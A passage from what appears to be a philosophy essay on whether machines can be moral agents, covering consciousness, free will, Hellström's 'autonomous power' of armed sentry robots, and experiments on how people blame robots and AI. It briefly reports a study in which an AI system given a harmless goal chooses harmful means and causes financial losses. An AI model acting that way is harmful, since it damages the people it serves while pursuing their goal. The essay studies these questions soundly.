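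The argument also doesn't address whether choosing freely involves consciousness. Even if every step is correct, it shows only that moral agents are conscious. Himma would need a separate argument about free choice, perhaps that one cannot choose between options without being aware of them. For example, a sleepwalker who wanders out of the front door has not chosen to leave rather than stay.

This is persuasive, but "aware" has two meanings. Semler distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, which a mental state has if other mental systems, such as memory and reasoning, can use its contents. She agrees that moral agency requires access consciousness. The sleepwalker plausibly fails to choose because information about her options does not reach her reasoning. If so, the example supports requiring access consciousness, which a machine might have without feeling anything.

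### Semler's robot without consciousness

Semler imagines computer scientists and philosophers trying to build a robot that is a moral agent, by which she means roughly a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. They can give the robot any sophisticated capacity except phenomenal consciousness. She argues that they could succeed, at least in principle. Several philosophers already accept that people can exercise moral agency without being conscious of their reasons at the time. Semler makes the more controversial claim that a being that is never conscious could have the capacity for moral agency.

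Semler begins with action. On the standard theory, an event is an intentional action if mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. She argues that these states need not feel like anything. Someone who believes that Switzerland is a country will take her passport to Zurich, but having that belief doesn't feel like anything. Someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. So a robot could have beliefs and desires, and act on them, without having feelings.

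Moral concepts look harder, because some of them concern feelings. A robot that had never been in pain would lack the first-person part of the concept of pain. But people also think about pain in the third person when somebody else is hurt, and Semler thinks this is enough for moral purposes. The robot could know that beings in pain want it to stop, that pain affects how they act, and that causing it is bad.

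Raffaele Rodogno objects that nobody can fully grasp moral wrongness without moral emotions. He compares someone who lacks them to a blind person with a device that identifies the light frequencies of whatever she touches. She can make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make, but she misses the links between colours and moods. Semler answers that she would still have the concept of red and could learn about the links from others, for instance that blue makes people feel calm.

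Responsiveness to moral reasons has three parts in Semler's account. She describes a man who can take a quick path home and injure a bystander, or take a slower path and hurt nobody. He has to notice that the injury is morally relevant, and he has to count it as a reason against the quick path. He also needs what she calls regulative control, which means he can change his decision in light of his reasons and would have decided differently if different reasons had been salient. Feelings often help people do all of this, but they also lead people astray, as when self-interest makes it hard to do the right thing. Semler concludes that feelings are one way of responding to moral reasons and that there could be others.

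Semler borrows a list of the abilities involved in moral understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills. A person who understands why something is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case. Semler argues that none of these abilities requires feeling. She adds that we understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though nobody can imagine what that suffering is like for the octopus.

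Carissa Véliz agrees that we can empathise with kinds of pain we have never felt, but thinks we need some sense of what pleasure and pain are. Semler's examples do not easily answer this objection, because the people in them all have that sense. Semler admits that her claim is partly speculative, since no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She replies that it is unclear how a little experience of one's own would supply the understanding. Having been sad, for example, does not give someone an understanding of what depression is like for another person. This is a reasonable challenge to Véliz, but it does not show that a being with no experience at all could understand morality.

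Semler challenges Himma most directly with a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly as a human does but has no experiences. In her example, the zombie has harmed someone, knows that this was wrong, can explain why, and offers to compensate the victim. Semler sees no good reason to deny that it is morally responsible merely because it doesn't know how it feels to be harmed. She concedes that it would be out of place to praise such a being in order to make it happy, but thinks it could still be praiseworthy.

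She also concedes that her argument will not convince people whose theories of responsibility give emotions a central role. Himma's view is close to theirs, since he appeals to pride and shame. The two therefore disagree mainly about whether a being can deserve blame it cannot feel, and Semler's account of the four capacities does not settle that question.

### Whether the reply covers free choice

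Semler cites and answers Himma's claim that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. Free will is not among the four capacities she discusses. She allows in a footnote to her thesis that freedom might be necessary for moral agency, but doesn't elaborate there.

Regulative control comes closest to Himma's free choice, and B lacks it after the injection, since no reason could have made him hold back. If free choice is this kind of control, Semler's argument applies to it, and a being could choose freely without being conscious. B's case even counts slightly against Himma, because a feeling overwhelms him. No drug could enrage a being without feelings, though a fault in its program might damage its control just as badly.

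Her argument doesn't cover free choice as incompatibilists understand it. A being could respond to reasons in every way she describes even in a deterministic world, where nobody could have done otherwise given the same past and laws. She ends by challenging her opponents to name a further capacity that moral agency requires and that itself requires consciousness. An incompatibilist could name this kind of freedom, but would then have to show that moral agency requires it and that only a conscious being could have it. Himma's appeal to what people generally think gives little support to the first claim, and his argument about pride and shame doesn't address what such freedom involves.

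A libertarian might try to fill the gap by claiming that the person herself, rather than any event in her brain, starts the action in a free choice, and that only a conscious subject could do this. Even then, the argument would exclude machines only if they could not be conscious, and Himma thinks some could be.

Semler does not think that any existing AI system is a moral agent. She argues in her thesis that current systems lack the mental states needed for intentional action and have only minimal moral competence. If she is right about the mental states, these systems fail the first element of Himma's definition, and they perform no actions that could be free or unfree.

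## An armed sentry robot: Hellström on autonomous power and blame

Himma and Semler disagree about what a machine would need to deserve blame, whereas Hellström asks which machines people will in fact blame. His paper on military robots, published online in 2012 and in print in 2013, is mainly about weapons that can fire without a person pressing a button.

One of them is the Samsung SGR-1, a stationary sentry developed for the demilitarized zone between North and South Korea. It uses cameras, heat sensors and a laser range finder to detect and identify targets by day and night. It can carry machine guns, or a device whose tone makes intruders so nauseous that they drop to the ground. An operator can control it, but in automatic mode it fires on its own. Another is the Phalanx, a machine gun on a rotating base that defends ships against missiles. In automatic mode, its computer tracks approaching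 objects by radar and decides from their speed and direction whether to shoot.

### Autonomous power

Engineers would call both weapons autonomous, but Hellström thinks the word leaves out too much. He considers Franklin and Graesser's often-cited definition, in which an autonomous agent senses its environment and acts on it over time, pursuing its own agenda and affecting what it will sense later. Franklin and Graesser noticed that a thermostat fits this definition, and Hellström adds that a landmine does too. It senses a footstep and explodes, which affects what it will sense in future, and nobody is controlling it at the time. So a landmine is fully autonomous, though nobody would blame it for the harm it causes.

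Hellström therefore ranks machines by autonomous power, which depends on how much an agent can do on its own through actions, interactions and decisions. Actions are the ways it affects the world. Interactions cover its awareness of its surroundings and how it adapts to them. Decisions refers to the algorithm that controls what it does in different situations, including any ability to learn from experience.

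A landmine senses only whether something has set off its trigger, and its only action is to explode if something has. In automatic mode, the SGR-1 also acts without an operator, but it combines data from several sensors, has to identify what it detects, and may have both a lethal and a non-lethal response. It therefore has far more autonomous power than the mine.

Hellström gives even a crossbow slightly more than zero autonomous power, because it carries the arrow towards the target by itself. A Tomahawk cruise missile ranks higher, since it navigates by comparing the terrain below with stored maps and pictures. Fictional humanoids such as the Terminator rank near the top. A robot vacuum cleaner also has a good deal of autonomous power, but Hellström leaves it aside because it can't kill anyone. He is interested in machines that can kill as a result of a complex internal decision process,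 and he counts the SGR-1 and the Phalanx among them.

Hellström admits that autonomous power is a vague concept and that he placed the machines on his scale by intuition. He gives no method for comparing machines that rank high on one part of autonomous power and low on another. The Phalanx, for example, does little except shoot but calculates a great deal first, while a vacuum cleaner can roam a whole house on fairly simple rules.

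### The prediction about blame

Hellström's central proposition is that the more autonomous power a robot has, the more we tend to hold it morally responsible. Suppose an SGR-1 in automatic mode shoots a farmer who has wandered into the zone. Nobody pressed a button, so it is natural to say that the robot decided to fire. Few people would say that a mine or a remote-controlled gun had decided to kill the farmer.

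Hellström doesn't expect people to blame the sentries of 2012, though. He thinks robots would probably need much more autonomous power before anyone regarded them as even partly responsible. This might happen once soldiers gave robots orders such as "Secure that hill" and left them to work out the details.

Blaming the robot need not excuse anyone else. Hellström says responsibility is not a fixed quantity, so a commander who gives some to a subordinate keeps her own. He compares robots with small children, whose parents share responsibility for what the children do.

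Hellström supports the proposition mainly with the way people hold each other responsible. A politician has wide freedom to choose among many options and bears heavy responsibility for a war. A commander works within limits that the politicians set, and a soldier under strict orders has less room still. At each step down, people have less autonomous power and others hold them less responsible.

But other things change along the chain of command too. The politician usually knows more about the war than the soldier does, and she can more easily refuse to take part. These differences might explain why we blame her more.

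The blame a person deserves can also change while his autonomous power seems to stay the same. Suppose rebels kidnap a general's children and threaten to kill them unless he shells a village. He commands the same army as before and can plan the attack in as much detail, but most people would blame him less than if he had shelled the village unprompted. If his autonomous power is unchanged, it leaves out something that matters to blame. Or perhaps he is no longer acting "on his own" in Hellström's sense, in which case that phrase already includes some idea of free choice.

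Hellström allows that other factors affect blame, such as how human-like a robot is. He says that most people would assign no responsibility to a cruise missile, but that this might change if the missile talked to the commander in flight and suggested new target coordinates. Such a missile would have more autonomous power but would also seem more like a person, so the example doesn't show which of these would make people blame it.

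### Punishing a robot that learns

The philosopher Robert Sparrow concluded in 2007 that armies should not use unpredictable robots, because nobody could be responsible for what the robots did and there would be no real way to punish them. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* quotes his example of an airborne weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge.

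Hellström accepts that this may be a reasonable conclusion about the robots of his day. But if a robot learns from experience, its behaviour will depend partly on what happens to it after it leaves the factory. This makes it harder to blame its builders, and Hellström thinks it also makes it more reasonable to blame the robot. If praise and blame change what the robot does, it may make sense to "punish" it (the quotation marks are his). He notes that roboticists already use a basic form of this called reinforcement learning, in which a system receives reward and penalty signals and adjusts its behaviour to increase its reward.

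If the sentry that shot the farmer could learn in this way, its owners could give it a large penalty so that it stops firing at people who carry farm tools. They would have a good reason to do so, since the penalty may prevent more deaths. But an email filter also changes when a user marks a message as spam, and nobody thinks the filter deserved the correction.

Hellström goes further and suggests that a robot that learns from blame may be worthy of blame, which Aristotle required of a responsible agent. This doesn't follow, because blame can change behaviour without being deserved. A teacher who scolds an innocent child may make her more careful in future.

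The robot that The Gradient describes is harder to dismiss. It would have "machine guilt", an internal state that represents an act as wrong and how serious the wrong was, and that causes the robot to revise its evaluation of such acts. Criticism from the people it works with would trigger this state. The guilt would not hurt, because the robot could not feel pain. Its moral abilities would also be limited to its own field, much as AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, would be no help at chess.

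The article argues that such a robot could be blameworthy, but that whether this is a reason to punish it depends on why we think it reasonable to punish people. A penalty could correct the robot's behaviour, if that is the aim, but a robot that cannot suffer is a poor candidate for punishment meant to make wrongdoers suffer as they deserve.

Unlike the email filter, a robot with machine guilt would represent what it had done as wrong. It still might not have free will, because reasons-responsiveness concerns what it could do when it acted, and it learns from blame only afterwards. The sentry may learn not to shoot farmers after being blamed for shooting one, but when it fired, it could not recognise a reason to hold its fire. A person in that position usually has an excuse, unless she ought to have learned earlier.

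In another answer to Sparrow, Hellström suggests that a society could accept shared responsibility for robots' mistakes, as it does for road traffic, instead of blaming the robots. People die because of decisions about speed limits and road budgets, but we rarely hold anyone responsible for those deaths, because we think the benefits of traffic outweigh its harms.

### What Hellström says about free will

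Hellström mentions free will twice, first in his discussion of the landmine. Someone might object that a landmine is not very autonomous, because it explodes as part of its maker's agenda and has no agenda of its own. Hellström replies that it is hard to define an "own agenda" without using "equally anthropomorphic concepts like free will and determinism". (Determinism is an odd example of an anthropomorphic concept, since it is a thesis about the whole universe.) He then introduces autonomous power, which he can define without settling the matter, so he has a reason to leave free will out of his definition.

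The second mention of free will follows a short summary of Aristotle. Hellström says that later discussion of moral responsibility branched off into "hard and open issues involving intention, consciousness, free will and determinism", and that robots don't make things simpler. He treats responsibility as a quality that people assign to others, in varying degrees, according to some system of norms, and declines to take up "the objective nature of moral responsibility".

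Neither passage claims that moral agency requires free will, and the paper never argues for that claim. But Behdadi and Munthe cite Hellström for it, and the best case for their reading is his use of Aristotle. As Hellström summarises him, Aristotle holds that only agents with a capacity for decision can be responsible, and only for voluntary actions. A voluntary action must originate in the agent, who must also be aware of what she is doing. The origin requirement is close to source control. Hellström also says autonomous power captures the key factors in how we assign responsibility to human beings, including the capacity for decision. One could infer that he requires a kind of free will under another name.

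Hellström's paper implies, at most, that people look for something like free will when they decide whom to blame, which is a claim psychologists can test. Hellström presents Aristotle as one of the first to construct a theory of responsibility, but he doesn't defend the theory. He keeps the capacity for decision but makes it a matter of degree, and he adds in a footnote that he equates a robot's internal decision process with intention only from an observer's perspective. He sets aside the question of whether the robot has the right kind of control, which would matter to someone who thought that responsibility required free will.

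### Experiments on autonomy and blame

Hellström cites several experiments, including one that Friedman ran with Lynette Millett after her paper with Kahn. Friedman and Millett (1995), in *It's the Computer's Fault*, interviewed 29 male computer science students in California for an hour and a half each. The students considered two stories, one about a computer that gives a cancer patient too much radiation and one about a computer that rejects a qualified job applicant. In the three versions of each story, the computer worked alone, a low-status employee operated it, or an expert with authority oversaw it.

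On average, 21% of the students, or about six people, consistently blamed the computer. Hellström reports this as the share who held it morally responsible, but judging by their reasons, many of them may have meant only that it helped cause the harm. When students blamed the computer, 96% of their justifications referred to its part in the events that led to the harm, whereas when they blamed people, 80% referred to a failure to meet some reasonable standard, such as negligence.

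They also blamed the computer about as often when an expert oversaw it as when it worked alone. This is only weak evidence against Hellström's proposition, because 29 students are too few to reveal a modest difference.

The clearest support comes from *Who Should I Blame?* (Kim and Hinds, 2006), an experiment that varied a delivery robot's autonomy and whether it explained its behaviour. As Hellström describes the experiment, the robot either asked a person for confirmation at one stage or decided by itself whether to continue. People gave the more autonomous robot more of the credit and blame, and gave less to themselves and the other participants. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* points out that this happened even when the autonomous behaviour did not directly contribute to the task. If so, people were not simply blaming the robot for causing more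 of the outcome.

Hellström also says that people in this experiment blamed the robot less when it explained itself. Kim and Hinds say in their own summary that the robot's explanations made people blame the other participants less, but did not make them blame the robot less.

The experiment supports a link between blame and autonomy, but Hellström also claims that autonomous power matters more than autonomy. Kim and Hinds did not test this claim, because their two robots differed in whether they needed permission, not in how much they could do. A better test would compare a simple device that acts alone, such as a landmine, with a sophisticated one that needs permission to fire.

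A later study by Furlough, Stokes and Gillan extends the result to robots under human supervision. According to a report by North Carolina State University, people usually blamed the robot for errors when they learned that it was autonomous and that a human was only monitoring it.

In another experiment, published the same year as Hellström's paper, participants could win $20 by finding seven objects, with a humanoid robot called Robovie as judge. All of them found enough, but Robovie insisted that they had found only five. The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) reports that 65% of participants said the robot was at least partly to blame. According to The Gradient, nobody held a vending machine accountable, and most people held a human being fully accountable. Hellström's proposition predicts this order.

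But Robovie had very little autonomous power, because the experimenters were controlling it from out of sight. Most participants (71%) believed it was operating entirely on its own. People evidently respond to the autonomous power they think a robot has, and Hellström's proposition should probably be reworded to reflect this.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment on software more like today's AI agents. Participants read about a user who gives an AI system a harmless goal. The system chooses harmful means of reaching it and causes financial losses. They rated the system as more of a cause than the user, more to blame, and better able to foresee the outcome. In their explanations, 20% mentioned the system's autonomy and 6% its capability.

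This fits Hellström's prediction, but the experiment had only one version of the story, so it can't show how much the system's autonomy mattered. The paper mentions other possible explanations, such as that the system acted closer in time to the loss and that the user had done nothing wrong.

The evidence is also mixed on whether people blame machines as much as they would blame a human for the same thing, according to *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*. Shank and DeSanti found that people judged AI systems that had broken moral norms much less harshly than humans, but other researchers found that people blamed machines about as much as humans or more.

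Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" has many meanings. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, separated eight of them in two experiments with 200 participants each. Participants read about an AI system or a human who made bail decisions or advised on them. They blamed the two about equally and saw them as similar causes of the outcome, but they gave the human more of the kinds of responsibility that concern the present and future rather than the past, a difference that an experiment measuring only blame would miss.

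People who blame an AI system do not necessarily care what happens to it. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), a review of the research, reports that people perceive a moderate degree of moral agency in AI. But when Pauketat and Anthis asked about moral concern, people placed AI and robots further from the centre of their concern than apple trees and murderers. Most people apparently have no difficulty with the idea that an agent can act wrongly even if hardly anyone can mistreat it.

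### Experiments on free will

None of these experiments shows that people blame machines because they think the machines have free will. In *Holding Robots Responsible*, Bigman, Waytz and colleagues predict that people will see robots as more responsible as they become more autonomous. They say such judgements depend partly on perceived free will, along with awareness of the situation, intentionality, human likeness and the capacity for harm.

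Most of Friedman and Millett's students (79%) said that computers can make decisions. Whichever answer they gave, nearly all (95%) justified it by saying that computers are deterministic, follow rules or lack free will. They agreed about how computers work but disagreed about whether a deterministic process could be a real decision, much like compatibilists and incompatibilists.

The most direct evidence comes from Andrew Monroe, Kyle Dillon and Bertram Malle, whose two experiments Brown University (2014) describes. In the first, 197 online volunteers each read about one of five characters:

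- a normal human,
- an "akratic" human who could not use his thoughts to control his actions,
- a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body,
- an artificial intelligence in a human body, or
- an advanced robot.

The character broke seven rules of varying seriousness. The volunteers rated how much blame it deserved, then said whether it could choose, whether it could form intentions and whether it had a soul.

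The volunteers blamed the normal human and the cyborg most, and the akratic human and the robot least. They generally thought that the akratic human had a soul but no free will, and that the cyborg had free will but no soul. The best predictors of judgements of both free will and blame were the ability to choose intentionally and freedom from other people's control. The second experiment, with 124 new volunteers, had similar results. Whether a character had a soul barely predicted judgements of free will and did not predict blame, although 68% of the volunteers believed in souls.

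The akratic man resembles the woman who can never act on her moral conclusions, and the volunteers rated him low on blame, which suggests that many people would at least hesitate to blame her. This is some evidence for Himma's statement that people generally think free choice is necessary. But the volunteers seem to have an ordinary psychological idea of free choice, which they could apply without a view about souls. Malle's team thinks people could come to see a robot as having free will if they believed it could make independent, intentional choices.

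Even the low-rated robot got some blame. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* reviews a five-character study, apparently this same one, in which the advanced robot's rating was close to the midpoint of the scale. Either some people think a robot can choose, or they are willing to blame something that cannot.

Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) add that trying to change people's general belief in free will has little or no effect on their moral judgements. They think this is because people judging a wrongdoer consider whether that agent could choose, rather than consulting a general theory of free will. If so, a proof of determinism would not lead most people to withdraw their blame. They would need to learn something more specific, such as that the wrongdoer could not control himself.

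Other studies suggest that people also think an agent must be conscious to be free. In *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility* (2015), Joshua Shepherd asked people to imagine machines that look, talk and act just like humans. One of them, Sal, finds a wallet and either steals it or returns it. Participants tended to judge Sal free and responsible when they read that the machines were conscious, and tended not to when they read that the machines were not, even though Sal behaved the same way.

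Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?* (2020), built on this work and also tested a factor that matters to Hellström, whether a robot learns from experience. In the first study, 324 American undergraduates read about robots or humans doing the same everyday things, such as comparing two boxes of cereal and putting one back. Some read that the robots learned from experience, and others that programmers had put in everything the robots needed to know. Participants gave the robots much less free will and responsibility than the humans. They gave the learning robots no more of either than the pre-programmed ones, and a second study with 278 undergraduates had the same result.

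Hellström argues that the ability to learn will be decisive in whether we are inclined to hold robots responsible, so this is a difficulty for his argument, but it does not refute it. The students read only a few sentences about learning and may have continued to think of all robots as pre-programmed. The robots in the story also learned things like languages, while Hellström's argument concerns a robot that learns from praise and blame.

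The second study also varied whether the robots were conscious. Students attributed slightly more free will to conscious robots, a difference that only just reached statistical significance, but did not hold them more responsible. Shepherd had found increases in both, so it remains uncertain how closely people connect free will and responsibility in machines.

Nahmias and colleagues also examined why consciousness affected the students' judgments about free will. Statistically, the students' beliefs about whether the robots could feel emotions, from fear to guilt and pride, accounted for the whole effect. Whether they thought the robots could experience sounds or smells made no difference. Nahmias and colleagues suggest that people see an agent as free only if its choices can matter to it. Himma appeals to similar feelings, but when discussing accountability rather than free choice.

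### Being inclined to blame and being justified

Hellström says that even if we are inclined to assign responsibility to robots, we are not necessarily justified in doing so. In the Robovie experiment, for example, most participants thought the robot was acting on its own, when in fact a person was controlling everything it did. If they blamed the robot for that reason, they were wrong, no matter how many of them agreed.

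People may also blame machines out of self-interest. *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine* reports earlier evidence that people tend to blame AI when doing so benefits them, and notes that an AI system faces none of the consequences a human would. Many of the researchers Hellström cites fear that people will use robots to escape responsibility. He takes this seriously and wants to understand why people blame robots, partly so that designers can control unwanted tendencies to blame them.

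Dismissing such blame because experts do would be just as hasty. According to Stuart and Kneer's *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), philosophers consider blaming robots patently absurd, although other people do it in some contexts. Either group could be mistaken. Whether the sentry deserves blame for killing the farmer depends on facts about the sentry that no survey of observers can supply, such as whether it could have recognised a reason not to shoot.

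Experiments can still test arguments that rely on common opinion. When Himma presents free choice as something people generally think a moral agent needs, it is fair to ask whether they do think so, and what they mean by it. Nahmias and colleagues add that a theorist who denies that free will requires consciousness should explain why most people think it does and why they are wrong. The theorist could reasonably answer that people have never met a being that behaved like a person but wasn't conscious, so they may have had no reason to separate free will from consciousness.

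Hellström's distinction between being inclined and being justified raises a problem for his own view. If moral responsibility is only a quality that people assign, it isn't obvious what could make an assignment unjustified. He could answer, with philosophers such as P. F. Strawson who treat blame as a social practice, that the practice has standards of its own. These rule out, for instance, blaming a robot to protect oneself or because of a false belief about who was controlling it. They would explain why such blame is unjustified without appealing to free will. But suppose people blamed a learning sentry honestly, with full knowledge of how it worked, and blaming it made it safer. An incompatibilist would still ask whether the sentry could have held its fire, given exactly the same past and laws of nature. Hellström's paper gives no reason to accept or reject that requirement.

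## A machine that acts rightly but cannot be blamed: moral agency without free will

Whether the sentry could have held its fire affects whether it deserves blame, but perhaps not whether shooting the farmer was wrong. In *Machine Ethics* (2007), the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson use a similar distinction to defend building machines that behave ethically. They grant that a being needs free will "in some sense" to be held morally responsible, and that it would be difficult to establish that a machine has it. But they think a machine without free will could still do the morally correct thing and justify it by citing an acceptable principle.

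### A program that advises on refused treatment

The Andersons' own program deals with a dilemma that health-care workers often face. A competent adult refuses a treatment that a nurse has recommended, and the nurse can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties are relevant: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harming him and to promote his welfare. The program receives numbers that represent how far each option satisfies or violates each duty.

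The duties can conflict, so the program needs a rule for weighing them. The Andersons started with cases on which they assumed ethicists agree and used inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for a general rule to fit a set of examples. In Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, they trace this approach to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed generalising from intuitions about particular cases, testing the result on further cases, and repeating the process. The rule their program found was to try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or seriously set back his welfare.

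Suppose a patient will probably die without an antibiotic but refuses it because of an irrational fear of medicines. The program recommends trying again to persuade him and can cite the rule behind that recommendation. If he had understood the danger and refused for settled reasons of his own, the same rule would favour accepting his decision.

The ability to cite a rule matters to the Andersons. They borrow James Moor's distinction between an implicit ethical agent, which behaves well because its designer built in safeguards, and an explicit one, which works out what to do from ethical principles. They think a machine that gives correct answers without a principle behind them lacks something essential. Their program does better than many people in one respect, because the rule it cites determines its recommendation, while people often think of their reasons after they decide.

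But somebody else has to judge how autonomous the patient's refusal is and enter the number. The program's recommendation also might be right only as the correct answer to a moral problem, in the way a calculator's answer to seven times eight is right. The calculator has no obligation to multiply correctly and does nothing wrong if it breaks. The Andersons would need a further argument to show that the program acts rightly, as a conscientious nurse does.

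### Right and wrong, attribution and blame

The claim that moral agency requires free will might mean that free will is necessary for doing right or wrong, for having the wrong attributed to oneself, or for deserving blame. These usually go together in ordinary life, but one can occur without the others. A court clerk who reads out an unjust sentence takes part in a wrong, but the sentence is the judge's and doesn't reflect the clerk's own sense of justice. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because the pharmacist mislabelled the bottle has done something she should not have done, and it was her own act, but she doesn't deserve blame for it.

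Suppose the program recommends accepting the frightened patient's refusal, the nurse follows the recommendation, and the patient dies. The recommendation was wrong at least in the sense that a calculator's answer can be wrong. It is less clear whether the program itself acted wrongly or, like the clerk, only passed on what others had decided.

Behdadi and Munthe read the Andersons as allowing that a machine can act wrongly while denying that the wrong can be attributed to it. They see this as a drawback, because we normally take a moral agent to be at least a being whose wrong acts reflect on it. But in the passage Behdadi and Munthe quote, the Andersons deny only that the machine is responsible, so they could still attribute the wrong to it.

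### Floridi and Sanders on mindless morality

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) attribute wrongs to machines. They imagine observing two hospital attendants, H and W, through a camera. Each records information about a patient, makes flexible decisions, and revises its procedures based on which treatments have worked. Then H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human and the other is a machine, but Floridi and Sanders don't tell the reader which. They argue that if we can't tell which is which from what we observed, we should count both as moral agents.

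They require three things of an agent:

- **Interactivity:** it and its environment can act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its own state without an immediate outside stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

An agent is a moral agent if it is capable of an action that can cause moral good or evil. An earthquake can kill people, but it is not a moral agent because it doesn't meet the conditions for being an agent.

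Whether something meets these conditions depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer takes into account. They illustrate this with Menace, a machine that the researcher Donald Michie built in 1961 from about 300 matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position on the board and contains coloured beads that stand for possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and plays that move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads it played. After a draw she adds another bead of the same colour to each box used, and after a win she adds three. Losing moves therefore become rarer, until Menace no longer loses.

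Someone who watches one game sees Menace respond to its opponent but can't see it learn. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its way of playing change, so at this level Menace is adaptive and counts as an agent. Someone who can also see the beads finds only a fixed procedure for adding and removing them, so at this third level Menace isn't adaptive and therefore isn't an agent.

This is awkward for a theory of moral agency. If a hospital machine harms a patient, its status as a moral agent should not depend on whether investigators have looked at its code. Floridi and Sanders reply that some levels of abstraction suit a given purpose better than others. They think a level that hides the code suits modern software, since users usually can't inspect it. However, investigators can often inspect the code.

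Floridi and Sanders give two replies to the objection that machines are not free. The first is that artificial agents are free in the sense of being non-deterministic, and the second is that such an agent could have acted differently had it chosen differently. The first reply is weak. On their own account, a system often looks non-deterministic only because the observer has left out the details that fix what it does next, whereas an incompatibilist asks whether anything fixes it, observed or not. The second reply uses the old analysis of "could have done otherwise", which fails for the kleptomaniac.

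But they don't need these replies, because their main claim is that moral agency doesn't require free will. Artificial agents have no psychology, so it would be ridiculous to blame them, but we "can rightly consider them sources of evils". They compare such agents to a search-and-rescue dog, which is the source of something morally good when it finds a missing person, even though the search is a game to the dog. People can modify, isolate or delete a harmful artificial agent without implying that it deserved this.

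In an earlier paper, *Artificial Evil*, Floridi and Sanders proposed a separate category for harms of this kind, alongside the moral evil that people do and natural evil such as floods. Such a category is useful when an adaptive program causes harm that no individual intended or could have foreseen, because calling the harm an accident suggests that nothing went morally wrong, while calling it a crime suggests that somebody is guilty.

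### Whether this changes the meaning of "moral agent"

An obvious objection is that Floridi and Sanders have kept the term "moral agent" but changed its meaning. According to Brey (2014), a moral agent in the classical sense can reason and act with reference to right and wrong, is subject to other people's moral expectations, and is morally responsible for its actions. Menace wouldn't meet any of these conditions even if its moves affected people's welfare. Himma could therefore agree that a machine might be a source of evil and still deny that it was a moral agent, without contradicting himself or Floridi and Sanders.

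Behdadi and Munthe add that the new definition rules out a serious moral position. Many people think that an agent who does wrong deserves blame simply for having done it, at least if she has no excuse. If "moral agent" covers beings that can do wrong but can never deserve blame, this view is false by definition. Behdadi and Munthe think Floridi and Sanders can partly avoid the problem by giving ethical reasons for separating wrongdoing from blame.

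The same complaint applies to anyone who gets the free will condition simply by making responsibility part of the definition of moral agency. Semler's distinction between deontic moral agents, whose actions can be wrong, and responsible ones would help. Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, goes further than Floridi and Sanders and argues that a machine may one day be morally responsible for something when no human is, whether or not anyone can punish it.

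Changing the meaning also has practical effects. Floridi and Sanders approve of letting investigators stop looking for a responsible individual once they have found an artificial source of evil. But the hospital might then stop asking who chose the training cases for its program. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* argues, against Floridi and Sanders, that a designer can remain fully responsible for an artificial agent's behaviour.

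The theory isn't necessarily wrong if the humans are blameless too. In 2004, Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which a learning machine causes harm that nobody who built or operated it could have predicted. Behdadi and Munthe report proposals to close such gaps by having designers, users and investors agree to share the responsibility. Although an agreement can settle who pays, it can't make people deserve blame for something they couldn't have foreseen. Humans also cause harm without anyone being guilty. If a driver with no history of illness has a seizure and hits a cyclist, somebody should compensate the cyclist, though nobody may be to blame.

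### "Ought" implies "can"

The case for a free will condition doesn't have to begin with a definition. Suppose robbers have handcuffed a lifeguard to her chair while a swimmer drowns. It seems false that she ought to swim out to him, because she can't. Philosophers express the general principle by saying that "ought" implies "can". Combined with two other plausible claims, it gives an argument that blame requires alternative possibilities:

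1. A person deserves blame for an act only if it was wrong.
2. If it was wrong, she ought not to have done it.
3. If she ought not to have done it, she could have refrained.
4. So she deserves blame only if she could have refrained.

David Widerker defended an argument of this kind in 1991. The argument is also a problem for the Andersons, because steps 2 and 3 imply that an act is wrong only if the agent could have refrained from it. They can't accept both steps and then say that alternatives matter only for blame. They could use "right" in the sense that applies to a calculator, which involves no "ought", but then their machine does less than they seemed to claim.

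How much this requires depends on what "can" means. The lifeguard lacks an opportunity, while a nurse who has never learned to resuscitate a patient lacks a skill. The Andersons' program has both the opportunity and the ability to recommend either option, in the sense that it would recommend the other if the numbers were different. If this is enough, the principle doesn't exclude the program. An incompatibilist will insist on a stronger sense of "can" that determinism rules out. The lifeguard example doesn't support that reading, because we don't need to know whether determinism is true to see that she can't help.

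Some philosophers reject the principle altogether. If a man gambles away the money he is due to repay a friend on Friday, he can no longer repay it on time, but it sounds odd to say that he is no longer obliged to. Defenders of the principle answer that he did wrong when he gambled, while he still had a choice, and that on Friday he owes his friend an apology and the money as soon as he has it.

The other main argument for the free will condition, which R. Jay Wallace developed in 1994, is that blaming someone who lacks free will is unfair. Holding someone to a moral demand exposes her to resentment and sanctions if she fails to meet it, and this is fair only if she can grasp the reasons behind the demand and govern her conduct by them. Wallace's condition is a form of reasons-responsiveness, so it doesn't require indeterminism.

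The argument from fairness does not seem to rule out blaming a program that has no feelings or interests. Harsh treatment is unfair to someone because it burdens her, and nothing burdens such a program. Shouting at it would be pointless, but doing so does not seem unfair to anyone. Someone who thinks a machine without control cannot deserve blame should therefore appeal to accuracy as well as fairness. Blaming an agent means regarding it as at fault, which may be untrue if it had no control.

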